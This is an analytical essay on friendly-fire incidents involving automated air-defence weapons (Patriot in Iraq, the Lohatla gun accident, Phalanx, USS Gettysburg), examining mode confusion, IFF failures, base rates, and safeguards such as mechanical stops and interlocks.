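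The Tornado's IFF fault shows that a safeguard can fail unnoticed. Ground crew tested the aircraft's encrypted IFF before engine start and it worked, but investigators found no firm evidence that it answered any challenge during the mission. They thought a power failure was the most likely cause, and some power failures gave no cockpit warning. The crew had a procedure for flying home without IFF, but they could use it only if they knew it had failed. The head of RAF Strike Command later recommended that every aircraft exchange an IFF challenge and response with a control authority after take-off.

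The board also counted the missing Mode 1 codes as a contributory factor. But a power failure can disable every IFF mode that shares the supply, and if that happened on the Tornado, the codes would not have helped that night.

The Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire, according to the Ministry of Defence. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, by the US Army psychologist Hawley (2007), puts the time at less than 10 seconds. The two figures may be measured from different moments. FlightGlobal reports that the operators were newly trained, had up to 50 tracks to monitor and fired when the jet was 25 kilometres away.

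If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained them to engage early. This is sensible against missiles, because an early first shot can leave time for a second, but firing early at a single unidentified track leaves less time to notice that the computer has misclassified it.

### The F/A-18: an order to get ready that fired the missiles

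After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted a "second look" before any further shot. According to Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, they left the system in automatic mode but told batteries to put their launchers on standby. A launcher on standby cannot fire. Patriot's behaviour towards a track that it classified as a missile now depended on two separate settings:

| | Launchers on standby | Launchers ready |
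|---|---|---|
| Semi-automatic mode | No launch | Launches if an operator authorises it |
| Automatic mode | No launch | Launches unless an operator stops it |

In semi-automatic mode, an order to ready the launchers only prepares them, but in automatic mode the same order makes the system fire if a supposed missile is already on the screen.

Early on 2 April, two F/A-18s were returning to the aircraft carrier USS Kitty Hawk after a bombing mission. Their route passed near Karbala, where Patriot batteries were protecting advancing troops against a feared chemical attack. Four accounts together give the sequence of events: CNA (2018), a research organisation that works for the US Navy; Hawley; the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), which reports US Central Command's summary; and *Blue On Blue* (Riggs, 2004), by a television reporter who had travelled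 with the Patriot battalion.

1. An American radar plane tracked both jets and reported them as friendly. Patriot tracked them as unknown and did not connect its tracks with the radar plane's.
2. One Patriot battery reported an Iraqi missile to the battalion's command centre, which also labelled the track as a missile.
3. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, detected the supposed missile and calculated that it was heading for the battery itself.
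4. The tactical director, the officer in charge at the command centre, gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready."
5. The second battery was in automatic mode, and within seconds it launched two interceptors.
6. They destroyed one of the jets and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

Hawley believes that the tactical director only wanted to be prepared, and either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. This is mode confusion, in which a person gives a command that would be right in one mode while the system is in another. The standby rule made the confusion especially dangerous because it prevented a launch only until somebody lifted it. The natural time to lift it was when a missile seemed to be approaching, which left a few seconds for the second look that commanders had wanted.

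A designer could prevent this in two ways. The system could switch to semi-automatic mode whenever launchers leave standby, so that a person must authorise the first shot, or the screen could warn the operator that making the launchers ready will fire at a particular track, and ask for confirmation. The first method is safer because the second depends on the operator reading the warning under stress, although the first could delay the response to a real missile by a few seconds.

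Central Command's summary says the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles, whereas the other three accounts describe an order to activate the launchers. This may only be a difference in wording, since Hawley himself calls the order "tantamount to an order to engage".

The accounts also differ on what the radars detected. According to CNA, Patriot misclassified the F/A-18 itself as a ballistic missile. Hawley says that radar interference produced a false track where there was no object, and that the interceptor flew towards it, switched on its own seeker near the end and detected the jet. Better classification rules would help prevent the first kind of error, while preventing the second requires radars that do not interfere with each other. Recordings might have settled the question, but Riggs reports that none of the battalion's data recorders worked. The Army had also lacked recordings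 of its own when it investigated the Dhahran clock error in 1991.

Central Command found that the matching reports made the operators at both batteries and the command centre "increasingly confident" that the missile was real. But if the same interference or software fault misled both radars, the second report gave no further evidence that the missile was real. The radar plane was a more independent source, and it had identified the jets correctly.

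Before the invasion, Riggs watched false missile tracks appear on Patriot screens in Kuwait, and soldiers told him they had never seen such tracks. A battery in Jordan had the same trouble. An internal Army report later concluded that sharing that battery's experience could have reduced the problem. The manufacturer's trainer in Kuwait could not reproduce the false tracks in an exercise, so crews could not practise recognising them.

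### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel of outside experts that advises the US defence secretary, reviewed Patriot's overall performance in the war and called its missile defence a substantial success. Patriot batteries engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending. Other sensors confirmed eight successes, and the panel judged the ninth probable. No attacking ballistic missile killed coalition personnel or damaged coalition property. Crews did not engage another six missiles because of where the computer predicted they would land, according to Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*. The Iraqi missiles were relatively slow and, unlike the Scuds of 1991, did not break up in flight, which made them easier to intercept. But their range was short, and commanders wanted to hit them at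 high altitude in case they carried chemicals, which made the task harder.

The Defense Science Board identified three shortfalls behind the attacks on friendly forces. The first was encrypted IFF, which "performed very poorly", as it had in many training exercises. The panel was puzzled that nobody had found the will to fix it.

The second was the lack of a shared air picture. Patriot, the radar planes and the Navy's Aegis ships did not have the communication links to exchange their tracks or the means to match them, although military planners tended to assume that they did both routinely. A battery could be "very much alone". The confusion also endangered Patriot crews. On 25 March, according to *Meaning-less Human Control*, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16. The pilot received a warning that a radar was targeting him and fired at the battery, which he believed to be an enemy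 missile site.

The panel's third criticism was that Patriot's largely automatic operation, with crews trained to trust the software, did not suit this war. It would suit a heavy missile attack, but in Iraq coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties in 30 days, more than 4,500 for every missile that Patriot engaged.

With so many more friendly flights than missiles, even a very accurate computer's missile reports would be unreliable. If Patriot mistook only 1 in 10,000 friendly flights for a missile, it would report about four false missiles over 41,000 flights, alongside nine real ones.

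| Friendly flights mistaken for missiles | False missiles | Real missiles | Chance that a reported missile is a friendly aircraft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 9 | 82% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.1 | 9 | 31% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.4 | 9 | 4% |

How far a crew should believe an alarm depends on both the computer's accuracy and how common real missiles are, which statisticians call the base-rate problem. If 100 missiles arrived in an hour while ten friendly aircraft were in the air, almost all of the same computer's alarms would be real, and the crew would be right to trust it. The best setting for Patriot can therefore change within a day even if the software stays the same.

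Several batteries may observe the same flight, and each observation is another chance of error. The panel estimated that the roughly 60 batteries deployed could have made millions of observations of friendly aircraft.

Improving IFF is the easiest way to reduce these errors, because the system mistakes an aircraft for a missile only when both the classification rules and IFF fail. Suppose the rules misjudge 1 flight in 1,000, IFF fails on 1 flight in 10, and the two failures are unrelated. Both would then fail on 1 flight in 10,000, which gives the four false missiles above. If better maintenance reduced IFF failures to 1 flight in 100, the expected number would fall to 0.4. This would not let more missiles through, because missiles do not answer IFF challenges.

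Hawley also often notes that 2 of Patriot's 11 engagements, or 18%, were against friendly aircraft. The other nine were against Iraqi missiles. The 18% measures how often Patriot was wrong when it fired. The risk to friendly aircraft was much lower, at two losses in 41,000 sorties, or 1 in 20,500. The percentage also depends on how many missiles the enemy fires. If Iraq had fired 90 missiles at defended areas instead of nine, the same two mistakes would have made up 2% of engagements. Because there were only eleven engagements, the underlying rate is very uncertain, with a standard 95% confidence interval of about 2% to 52%.

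### Why the crews believed the screen

One of the manufacturer's engineers told Hawley that the rules for Patriot's automatic mode derived from Safeguard, an American system designed to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Commanders would have accepted very high risks in a nuclear war, but Patriot works at lower altitudes, in airspace full of aircraft. When Patriot entered service in 1984, the official guidance was not to use automatic mode. The designers had included the mode because it was available and might be useful in some Cold War emergencies.

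In the 1991 Gulf War, ballistic missiles were too fast for semi-automatic mode, so crews switched to automatic, and the Army was convinced afterward that automatic mode worked. Hawley set out his objections in a 1992 working paper. After the 2003 shootdowns, one of the Army's investigators told him that the paper had "predicted everything".

His first objection was that Patriot's rules are brittle, meaning they work in ordinary cases and fail in unusual or ambiguous ones. A person who sees a "missile" descending towards a friendly air base might wonder whether it is an aircraft coming in to land, but a computer applying fixed limits checks only whether the track satisfies them.

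Operators who had doubts could do little about them. Hawley writes that automatic mode offers few "decision leverage points", places where a person can influence an engagement without taking over or stopping it. For instance, an operator might want the computer to keep engaging fast ballistic missiles but wait for approval before firing at anything that resembles an anti-radiation missile. Commanders improvised a leverage point by putting the launchers on standby, but standby could not block some shots and allow others.

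Most crews had little reason to doubt the system. Operational tests had shown that it sometimes misclassified tracks, but their training did not cover this. Hawley quotes a description of Patriot's culture as "Reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question." After 1991 the Army had shortened training and put less experienced soldiers at the consoles, apparently because operating the system seemed to require less of them. The officer who decided to fire at the Tornado was a 22-year-old second lieutenant fresh from training, according to *Meaning-less Human Control*.

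In *Myths of automation and their implications for military procurement*, Hoffman, Sarter and colleagues (2018) call it a common myth that automation needs less training. They write that operators gain the additional job of monitoring the machine. To intervene well, a Patriot operator must know how the computer reaches its decisions and when it tends to be wrong, which is harder to learn than a sequence of buttons. The Army's inquiry criticised the crews' training for relying on "rote drills".

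People are also poor at watching for something that almost never happens. In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air defence centre, asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep a crew vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". When that minute comes, the crew must spend part of it working out what is going on. A crew that has neither the time nor the knowledge to question the computer will let it fire. Hawley therefore concludes that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automatic.

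An Army board nevertheless recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, because there had been enough evidence to abort the interceptors in flight. Hawley thought this was hindsight, since the crews had done what the Army had taught them. Central Command eventually decided that no disciplinary action was warranted.

### Would more operator control have helped?

The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more involvement and control. Hawley's team had reached a similar conclusion in 2004, and asked for changes that would make soldiers the real decision makers. By 2017 Hawley was less hopeful, and wrote that reliable human supervision of a complex automated system is in many respects "an unreasonable performance expectation". He did not want to remove people, because the software could not cope with unusual cases either. But the board's remedy depends on operators supervising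 the system reliably, which the Patriot crews had just failed to do.

Some evidence suggests that crews can do better, though it comes from Riggs, who relied partly on unnamed Army sources. On the night White died, the symbol for the second F/A-18 also changed to a missile on the screen of another battery, about 100 miles further south. That battery had orders to launch, but it had more time, and its officers waited to examine the flight data and did not fire. The next day, the battery that had shot down White's jet saw 15 ballistic missile tracks at once and lost contact with the command centre. The crew had authority to fire but held back because they no longer trusted the system. The sources believed that those tracks were also friendly aircraft.

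The crew had time in the first case and a reason for suspicion in the second. Both can be dangerous in a real attack. A crew that has learned to ignore 15 symbols may also ignore the symbol for a real missile.

Suppose an operator checks each target in the base-rate example, which has four friendly aircraft mistaken for missiles and nine real missiles. If the operator catches half of the mistakes but delays 5% of the shots at real missiles until it is too late, the check saves two aircraft and lets through an average of 0.45 missiles. With two people in each aircraft, it saves four lives, so it is worthwhile as long as a missile that gets through kills fewer than about nine people on average. The Scud that hit the barracks at Dhahran killed 28, but many missiles hit nothing. A small change in the speed or accuracy of the check could determine whether it is worthwhile.

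Some checks take almost no time. Patriot could show whether a target was moving as fast as a missile or as slowly as an aircraft, but the operator had to press a tab to open a separate display. According to Riggs, the interceptors launched before anyone at White's battery had done so. A screen that always showed the speed beside the target's symbol would have removed this step. This would have helped most if the computer had misclassified a real aircraft, as CNA believes, because a false track could also have shown a false speed.

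CNA proposes moving more human judgement to an earlier stage. Before the F/A-18s took off, planners had decided to put Patriot batteries near Karbala and not to set up corridors for returning aircraft. Commanders could also have required batteries to compare their tracks with the radar plane's and to report planned engagements to a headquarters with a wider view. But asking a headquarters takes seconds that a missile crew may not have. The computer can apply a return corridor at once, and people can plan it when there is no missile on the screen. Planning ahead seems a better use of human judgement than asking two people in a van to catch a rare mistake in under a minute.

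### What the Army changed

After the second shootdown, commanders barred Patriot crews from putting launchers in fully automatic mode and told pilots to use the more reliable unencrypted IFF, according to Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile*. The Air Force, which controlled Patriot's operations, also barred crews from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. Hawley writes that this effectively took Patriot out of the war, because a ballistic missile often leaves too little time to ask. No more ballistic missiles came. In 2017 the Air Force still had to authorise any Patriot shot.

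The Army then rewrote much of the software and planned a larger control team at battalion headquarters, similar to the combat centre on an Aegis cruiser. The new team would take over firing decisions from the two soldiers in each battery's control van if it could build a better picture of the airspace quickly enough. Hawley's colleagues observed the operational test, for which the unit trained until the summer of 2006. Simulated shootdowns of friendly aircraft, and the conditions that lead to them, were still "all-too-frequent".

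The test crews had not reached the required standard, so that result does not prove that the new design was bad. Hawley cautions that nobody could separate the faults of the system from those of the training. The Army's evaluators did conclude that the existing training could not prepare operators for the new software. Army rules required a plan to correct any equipment fault found in a test, but did not require one for training faults. The request to release the software mostly left out the human problems.

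Crews now get better training, in which they practise situations like those of 2003 and learn how to question the computer's classification of a track. Hawley thinks the most important change is that the Army accepts the system can be wrong. But he reported in 2017 that courses were not much longer and that soldiers still left the consoles before they became proficient. Similar incidents still occurred in tests of new software, particularly when events departed from the script. He gives no counts, so readers cannot tell how far the risk had fallen.

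Friendly fire by ground-based air defences has continued. On the morning of 2 March 2026, less than a day after the drone strike on Port Shuaiba, Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15E fighters during an Iranian attack with aircraft, missiles and drones. All six aircrew ejected safely, according to CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026). Kuwait owns Patriot batteries, but CENTCOM did not say in the announcement which weapon was used, what caused the incident, or whether a person or a computer decided to fire.

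## Automatic guns that hit their own side: Lohatla 2007 and the Phalanx accidents

The Patriot batteries in Iraq fired at friendly aircraft because their computers misjudged what was on the radar. A gun can kill people on its own side without such an error, because a motor can turn its barrels towards them and its shells keep flying after they miss. In October 2007 an anti-aircraft gun at Lohatla, a South African army training ground, swung round and fired along a line of soldiers, killing nine. Phalanx, the automatic naval gun, has hit two friendly ships and a friendly aircraft. Physical limits on where a gun can point and who can stand in its line of fire could have prevented most of these accidents, whatever the software did.

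### Eight guns in a line

Defence Minister Mosiuoa Lekota described the accident to the South African National Assembly (2007) four days later. An artillery battery had lined up eight Oerlikon 35 mm guns 20 metres apart, facing north, to practise on ground targets 1,500 to 2,000 metres away. Each gun had two barrels and a crew of four. Two days before the accident, another battery had done the same exercise and fired 500 to 800 rounds from each gun without trouble. For the battery involved in the accident, 12 October was the first day with live ammunition.

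The gun has two firing modes. In electric mode the barrels move freely within safety boundaries stored in a computer. In manual mode the crew aims at the target and then clamps the barrels so they cannot move from side to side. All eight guns were in manual mode that morning.

1. The exercise began at 7 a.m.
2. The gun at the right-hand end of the line had a stoppage, which Lekota said happens from time to time.
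3. Technicians repaired it while the other seven guns kept firing. This was the normal drill.
4. After the repair, as the gunners continued firing, the gun swung all the way to the left and pointed along the line.
5. One barrel fired a burst that hit the next gun and killed or injured soldiers at every gun beyond it.

Besides the nine dead, 15 soldiers were injured. Lekota told Parliament that the barrel had fired 15 to 20 rounds in an eighth of a second, which is impossible. Each barrel fires about 550 rounds a minute, or nine a second, so that many rounds would take about two seconds. The written version of his statement, *M Lekota on accident during operation Seboka* (Lekota 2007), gives the time as "under a second", which is still too short. *Software acquitted* (Engelbrecht 2008) reports eight shells in two seconds, but eight shells would take less than one second. On any of these figures,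 the burst was over before anyone could have understood what was happening and pressed a stop button.

Nothing in the record suggests that the gun was autonomous at that moment. UNIDIR uses the term for weapons that, once launched, select and engage targets without further human intervention. At Lohatla, people had chosen the targets and aimed the guns, and the computer's firing boundaries applied only in a mode nobody was using.

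### From a software fault to a broken pin

The first newspaper accounts described something much more like a runaway robot. Hosken, Schmidt and du Plessis (2007), in *9 killed in army horror*, wrote that a "computerised" gun had sprayed hundreds of shells around a position of five guns until its two 250-round magazines were empty. Lekota's figures were eight guns, 137 rounds per magazine and at most 20 rounds fired. Within a week, The Register's *Cannon runs amok, kills nine fleshies* (2007) raised the possibility that a software glitch was to blame.

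Some evidence supported the software theory. Richard Young, an electronics engineer whose company had worked on upgrades to South Africa's air defence artillery in the mid-1990s, told ITWeb that he had seen a gun go out of control several times during firing trials. The testers had strung a rope between two steel poles to stop the gun from swinging, but it eventually knocked the poles down. Young had also heard that Oerlikon, the manufacturer, had warned that the gun was not designed for fully automatic control. The army automated its guns anyway, without Oerlikon's help because the country was under an arms embargo. But the trials took place about ten years before the accident, and Young's account does not explain how software could have moved a gun that its crew had set to manual and clamped.

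Jim O'Halloran, an air defence specialist at the military publisher Jane's, said the accident was "not a robot gone out of control" and suspected a simple mechanical failure. According to Engadget's *Software glitch "unlikely" to blame for deadly cannon incident, expert says* (2007), he thought a jammed shell might have gone off, ignited the other ammunition and sent the turret spinning.

In January 2008 Lekota announced the findings of a board of inquiry led by retired major general Johan Jooste. The board also blamed a mechanical failure, but a different one. Semono (2008), in *Lekota*, reports that the connection had broken between the traverse gearbox, which turns the gun sideways, and the "hand-motor actuator selector" lever. According to Engelbrecht, the board and the police both ruled out human negligence and software as causes.

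The lever's name suggests it switched the gun between turning by hand and by motor. If so, a break could have left the motor connected while the lever pointed to manual, which would explain why the gun swung so far. The findings Lekota made public did not confirm this. They also did not explain why the clamp failed to hold the barrels, or what made the gun fire once it had turned.

Inspectors found sheared pins in ten of the army's 48 guns of this type. At that rate, about 87% of randomly chosen batteries of eight guns would include at least one with a sheared pin. The fault was common but usually harmless, which made it hard to notice. A gun might fire hundreds of rounds with a broken pin, so a successful exercise two days earlier was weak evidence that the guns were safe, and only inspecting the pins could have shown whether they were.

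### The manufacturer's silence and the unpublished report

Lekota partly blamed the manufacturer, which he did not name. A pin had already failed on a similar gun in another country, and he said the manufacturer had neither reported this to South Africa nor explained how to correct or prevent it. The manufacturer's account is largely missing. Intertechnic, Oerlikon's local agent, did not respond to ITWeb's questions in October 2007, and Lekota said in January that he did not know whether the company accepted responsibility. The army kept the guns and continued to do business with the agent. Army Technology, which attributes the deaths to a design flaw, later reported a $446,898 order for spare parts under a contract with Intertechnic.

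Young disputed the finding that nobody had been negligent. He told Engelbrecht he was sure somebody had been, because his information suggested that nobody had fitted the gun's end-stops, physical barriers that keep a gun from turning outside a chosen arc. Young said that the end-stops would also have disconnected the gun's electrical and hydraulic systems, and that fitting them should be standard procedure. Pieter Groenewald, an opposition member of parliament, raised the same problem in Politicsweb's *RELEASE LOHATLHA REPORT*, saying that even if one pin had broken, the gun had other, static pins that limited its firing area.

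The full report could show whether the stops were in place. Lekota had promised an open investigation, but Mail & Guardian's *Row brews over Lohatla shooting report* (2008) reported that the government had not released the completed report. A later defence minister, Lindiwe Sisulu, confirmed that the report was finished. Citing the sensitivity of the accident, she told Parliament only that the chief of the defence force would brief her on the findings if she asked. The board's public findings cover only the broken pin, which could have made the gun swing, but a missing stop could also have let it swing too far.

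### What Phalanx was firing at

On 25 February 1991, the day of the Scud attack on Dhahran, the frigate USS Jarrett was escorting the battleship USS Missouri off Kuwait. When Missouri released chaff as a decoy, Jarrett's Phalanx, which was in automatic mode, fired a short burst at it. The US Department of Defense's *TAB H -- Friendly-fire Incidents* puts Missouri two to three miles away and cites its former executive officer, who estimated that four rounds hit the ship. Most had lost so much energy that they bounced off. One passed through a guest berth, but nobody was hurt.

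The Department of Defense places the accident during an Iraqi attack with a Silkworm anti-ship missile, which the British destroyer HMS Gloucester shot down. The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri's Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* places the missile attack before dawn, when Jarrett's gun was out of range, and the accident that afternoon. By then Gloucester had left, and another British destroyer mistook smoke from a burning oil well for a second missile and gave a warning. Missouri's chaff drifted down between the battleship and Jarrett, and Jarrett's gun locked on to it. This version seems more convincing because it distinguishes two alarms that are easy to merge in memory.

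It is unclear whether the gun followed its rules. The Department of Defense writes that it "malfunctioned" but does not identify a fault. A drifting chaff cloud should be too slow to pass Phalanx's three checks, on approach, path and speed. But newly launched chaff moves faster, and a radar can get a confusing reading of a spreading cloud's speed. The gun may have had a fault, or its rules may have allowed it to fire at an object that the designers had not considered. Either way, it had no working rule against firing toward a friendly ship.

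Two accidents in naval exercises did more harm. The commonly repeated accounts are short, so any explanation of the gun's behaviour is tentative. In October 1989 the Phalanx on the cargo ship USS El Paso shot down a target drone off the US East Coast. The gun then fired at the falling wreckage, and rounds hit the bridge of the assault ship USS Iwo Jima, killing an officer and wounding a petty officer. The gun probably followed its rules, since wreckage still moving fast towards a ship can pass all three checks. The rules did not cover a target already destroyed or a friendly ship behind it.

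In June 1996 the Japanese destroyer Yūgiri was practising in the Pacific on a target towed by an American A-6 Intruder when the destroyer's Phalanx gun shot down the aircraft instead. Both crew members ejected and survived. By the usual account, an inquiry found that the gunnery officer had ordered the gun to fire before the aircraft had left the gun's engagement area. Phalanx cannot distinguish friendly aircraft from hostile ones, so an approaching A-6 is a valid target under its rules. The officer mistakenly gave the gun permission to fire when both the aircraft and the towed target could qualify.

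### Limits on where a gun can point

A mechanical stop is a block or pin that the turning gun runs into. It works whether the gun turns too far because of a software error, a broken gear or an operator's mistake, provided it is strong enough, which the rope in Young's trials was not. At Lohatla the stops could have been set very tight. An arc of 10 degrees to either side is about 530 metres wide at a distance of 1,500 metres, which is wide enough for a row of ground targets, and the gun had to turn about 90 degrees to hit its neighbours. But an anti-aircraft gun needs to turn freely in combat, so crews must be able to remove the stops and may forget to put them back.

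A firing cut-out leaves the gun free to turn but breaks the firing circuit when the barrels leave a permitted sector. A switch on the mount can do this without a computer. At Lohatla, a cut-out would have worked if the burst came through the normal firing circuit, but not if heat or an explosion set off the rounds, as O'Halloran suspected. A mechanical stop, which keeps the barrels from turning outside the sector, would have protected the other crews in both cases.

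In electric mode, the Lohatla gun's turning limits were vulnerable to mechanical failure because they existed only in the computer, which depended on the motors and gears to enforce them. If a connection in the gearbox breaks, the gun may keep turning even after the computer signals it to stop at the boundary. Software monitors have the same weakness unless they can cut the power through a separate circuit.

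A ship's no-fire sectors have to move, because the direction to a friendly ship keeps changing. Jarrett's gun would have needed Missouri's current position, updated by radar or radio, and a ban on firing towards it. At two miles, a no-fire sector 10 degrees wide covers about 560 metres, roughly twice Missouri's length. It would block only one thirty-sixth of the horizon, but the gun could not engage a missile coming from that direction. A commander could reasonably accept that gap if another escort covered it.

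### Interlocks, shorter bursts and safer shells

An interlock prevents an action until a condition is met. The guns at Lohatla could have had a switch that allowed firing in manual mode only while the clamp was closed. Technicians could also have removed a key from the firing circuit and kept it until they had repaired the gun and turned it through its full arc without ammunition. On Yūgiri, an interlock could have kept the gun from firing until the towing aircraft had passed a certain bearing.

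Every interlock can also fail and leave a working gun unable to fire. If a gun has five of them and each works 99% of the time, the gun is available only about 95% of the time. A gun that can't fire interrupts training on a practice range, but on a ship under attack it could let a missile through. Designers therefore have good reason to let crews remove some interlocks in combat, and to display clearly when a crew has removed them.

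A person with a stop button would have been too slow at Lohatla. Hosken and colleagues report that an officer risked her life trying to stop the gun but failed. An automatic timer can cut the firing circuit after a fixed period, independently of the software. With a half-second limit, the barrel would have fired four or five rounds instead of 15 to 20. That might have saved some lives, but the first few shells were enough to hit the next crew.

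Such a limit does far more harm in missile defence than in a training exercise. If each Phalanx round has a 2% chance of stopping a missile, a two-second burst of 150 rounds succeeds 95% of the time, but a half-second burst of 37 rounds succeeds only 53%. A better rule for a gun like El Paso's would be to stop after each kill and require new permission before firing at anything that falls from the same place. But this rule also suits exercises better than combat, because a damaged missile can still hit the ship.

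The land-based Phalanx fires self-destroying ammunition, which protects people far behind the target. A round that destroyed itself after two kilometres would not have reached Missouri. Such ammunition would not have protected the soldiers at Lohatla, the nearest of whom were about 20 metres away, or the A-6, which the gun hit directly.

### Keeping people out of the way

Clearing the firing line would have been the surest protection at Lohatla. The guns stood close together for instruction, and seven crews stayed beside a gun that technicians had just repaired. If those crews had withdrawn until it had fired a few test rounds alone, the swing would probably have killed nobody, because, according to Lekota, the shells struck the victims from the right. Withdrawing would have taken a few minutes of training time for each stoppage.

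| Safeguard | Lohatla | El Paso | Jarrett | Yūgiri |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop or firing sector | Yes, if strong enough | Yes, if it excluded Iwo Jima | Yes, if it moved with Missouri | Yes, if it excluded the aircraft |
| Interlock | Possibly, by checking the clamp | Probably, by requiring new permission after a kill | Unlikely during a suspected attack | Yes, by waiting until the aircraft had passed |
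| Half-second limit on firing | No, but fewer casualties | Uncertain | Unlikely | Unlikely |
| Self-destroying shells | No | Depends on the distance | Yes | No |
| Nobody in the arc of fire | Yes | Yes | Impractical in combat | Yes, with an uncrewed towing aircraft |

After the accident, the army halted all firing of its 35 mm anti-aircraft guns, according to a parliamentary reply published by People's Assembly. Sowetan's *Doubts over weapons safety* (2007) reports that a soldiers' union wanted all similar weapons withdrawn until independent ballistics experts had certified them.

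The board recommended that the army inspect and maintain the guns before any further training, and train without live ammunition. It also recommended redesigning the gun for safer handling and retesting it before the army accepted it back. Semono's account of these recommendations does not mention end-stops or the spacing of the crews. A stronger pin would prevent the same failure from happening again, but end-stops and an empty firing line would also protect soldiers from faults that nobody has found yet.

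## People deciding against the same clock: USS Gettysburg 2024 and Flight 752, 2020

In two recent disasters, a person decided to fire at the wrong aircraft, even though requiring a person to authorise each shot is the usual remedy for automatic weapons that fire at the wrong thing. In December 2024 the captain of the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired on two American jets that his crew had mistaken for Houthi missiles. In January 2020 an Iranian operator fired at a Ukrainian airliner near Tehran, killing all 176 people aboard. Both men fired a second missile before anyone had corrected the first mistake.

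### Gettysburg: two missiles in 92 seconds

The Gettysburg directed air defence for the warships around the aircraft carrier USS Harry S. Truman, which was fighting the Houthis from the Red Sea. The Navy published its investigation a year later. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) gives only a one-sentence finding, but reporters reconstructed most of the night from the investigation's 152 heavily redacted pages. The table mainly follows Air Force Times. Times are in GMT on 21 December; it was already 22 December in the Red Sea when the ship fired.

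| Time (GMT) | In the air | On the ships |
|---|---|---|
| About 17:00 | Truman's jets leave to strike targets in Yemen | Many on the Gettysburg do not know when the jets will return, or by what route |
| About 18:00 to 21:00 | The strike group is without its main data link | Link 16, which shares positions between ships and aircraft, is down |
| Later that evening | Jets fly back to the carrier | Gettysburg's crew believes that all friendly aircraft have landed and labels two of them "unknown" |
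| 23:25 | First missile destroys a jet after its crew ejects | The strike group's lawyer notices friendly tracks where the screen had shown a missile |
| 23:26 | Second missile narrowly misses another jet | A voice on the radio says "Stop shooting at us" |
| Shortly afterwards | A third jet is approaching | Someone on the Gettysburg shouts "abort" and stops the next shot |
| Until about 23:30 | | The officer monitoring the battle for the admiral gives no order to cease fire |

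The two shots were 92 seconds apart, according to WHRO's *Navy finds USS Truman’s stint in Red Sea was marred* (2025), which also reports the shout. At that pace, the ship could have fired three more missiles after the first in the five minutes without a cease-fire order.

The crew had good reason to expect missiles. According to a US official quoted in TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released (Updated)*, the Houthis had answered the American strikes sooner than expected, and the strike group had shot down two anti-ship cruise missiles and two attack drones. Commanders had reassigned some of the strike jets to help defend the ships, which changed who would be flying where. The Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, told investigators that the change surprised him and that he had called his superiors to express concern.

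The pilot of the first jet saw the missile leave the ship and assumed it was meant for a drone. When it reached the top of its climb and turned towards him, he and his weapons officer ejected. The second crew watched this, saw another missile turn towards them and switched on their afterburners. "Give it one more second," their pilot said, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The missile's motor burned out, and it passed one or two plane-lengths behind them.

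Accounts differ on what saved the second crew. The Associated Press's *Takeaways from the Navy's investigations into 4 mishaps during Houthi campaign* reports that the ship stopped the missile shortly before impact. But both men in the jet felt the aircraft shake as the missile passed and saw the missile explode in the water. If they are right, nobody on the ship corrected the second mistake in time, and the two men survived because the missile ran out of speed.

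### Why the jets looked like missiles

The ship had several ways to recognise a friendly jet, and most of them were working badly.

| Source of information | What was wrong |
|---|---|
| IFF | It showed old replies, left some replies off the screen and failed to match others with the right track |
| Link 16 | It had failed repeatedly in the days and hours before, and the ship had trouble with the messages in which jets report their own positions |
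| The ship's radar | The crew had reduced its coverage so that a helicopter could land, and restored it only shortly before the shots |
| The radar plane overhead | Its radar had a fault |
| The plan for the night | The crew had not helped to write it, and the air defence briefing had not reached every unit |

The watch in the ship's control room changed while the jets were flying back. The Washington Times (2025) reports that the new operators did not know that IFF was faulty. To them, an aircraft without a valid reply looked like one that had failed to answer. In 2003 the Tornado crew had flown home without knowing that their transponder was broken, whereas on the Gettysburg it was the operators interpreting the missing replies who did not know about the fault.

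Reducing the radar coverage probably made misidentification more likely. A crew that follows a jet all the way from Yemen knows where it came from. If the radar loses the jet and finds it again close to the ship, the new track has no history, and during a missile attack the crew can easily mistake the jet for a missile.

The faults may have been less independent than the table suggests. Kevin Eyer, a retired captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, wrote in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* that one computer program had delayed IFF replies, the jets' position reports and messages from the sensors that recognise an aircraft by its radar. He counted three faults in that program. If he is right, three seemingly separate checks depended on the same flawed software. Eyer wrote before the investigation came out and relied on unnamed sources. The Navy has since confirmed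 part of his account. One Navy officer told reporters, including TWZ, that the IFF software problem affected the whole fleet, and another said the Navy had spent more than $55 million correcting Aegis faults.

Eyer also describes a safeguard in the missile system, which automatically sends a coded IFF challenge before any launch and will not fire at an aircraft that answers correctly. But if IFF fails and the reply gets stuck in the computer, the safeguard treats a friendly jet like any other silent object and permits the shot. A ship could guard against this by regularly challenging an aircraft it knows is friendly, such as the radar plane overhead. If no answer appears, the computer should mark IFF as unreliable on every operator's screen and stop counting a missing reply as evidence against a track.

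### Doubts that did not reach the captain

Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* reports that investigators found people across the strike group had "sufficient information and the time required to prevent the incident". The investigators therefore did not accept that the equipment had made the mistake inevitable. They found that the strike group lacked "forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up insistently when a superior is about to make a mistake.

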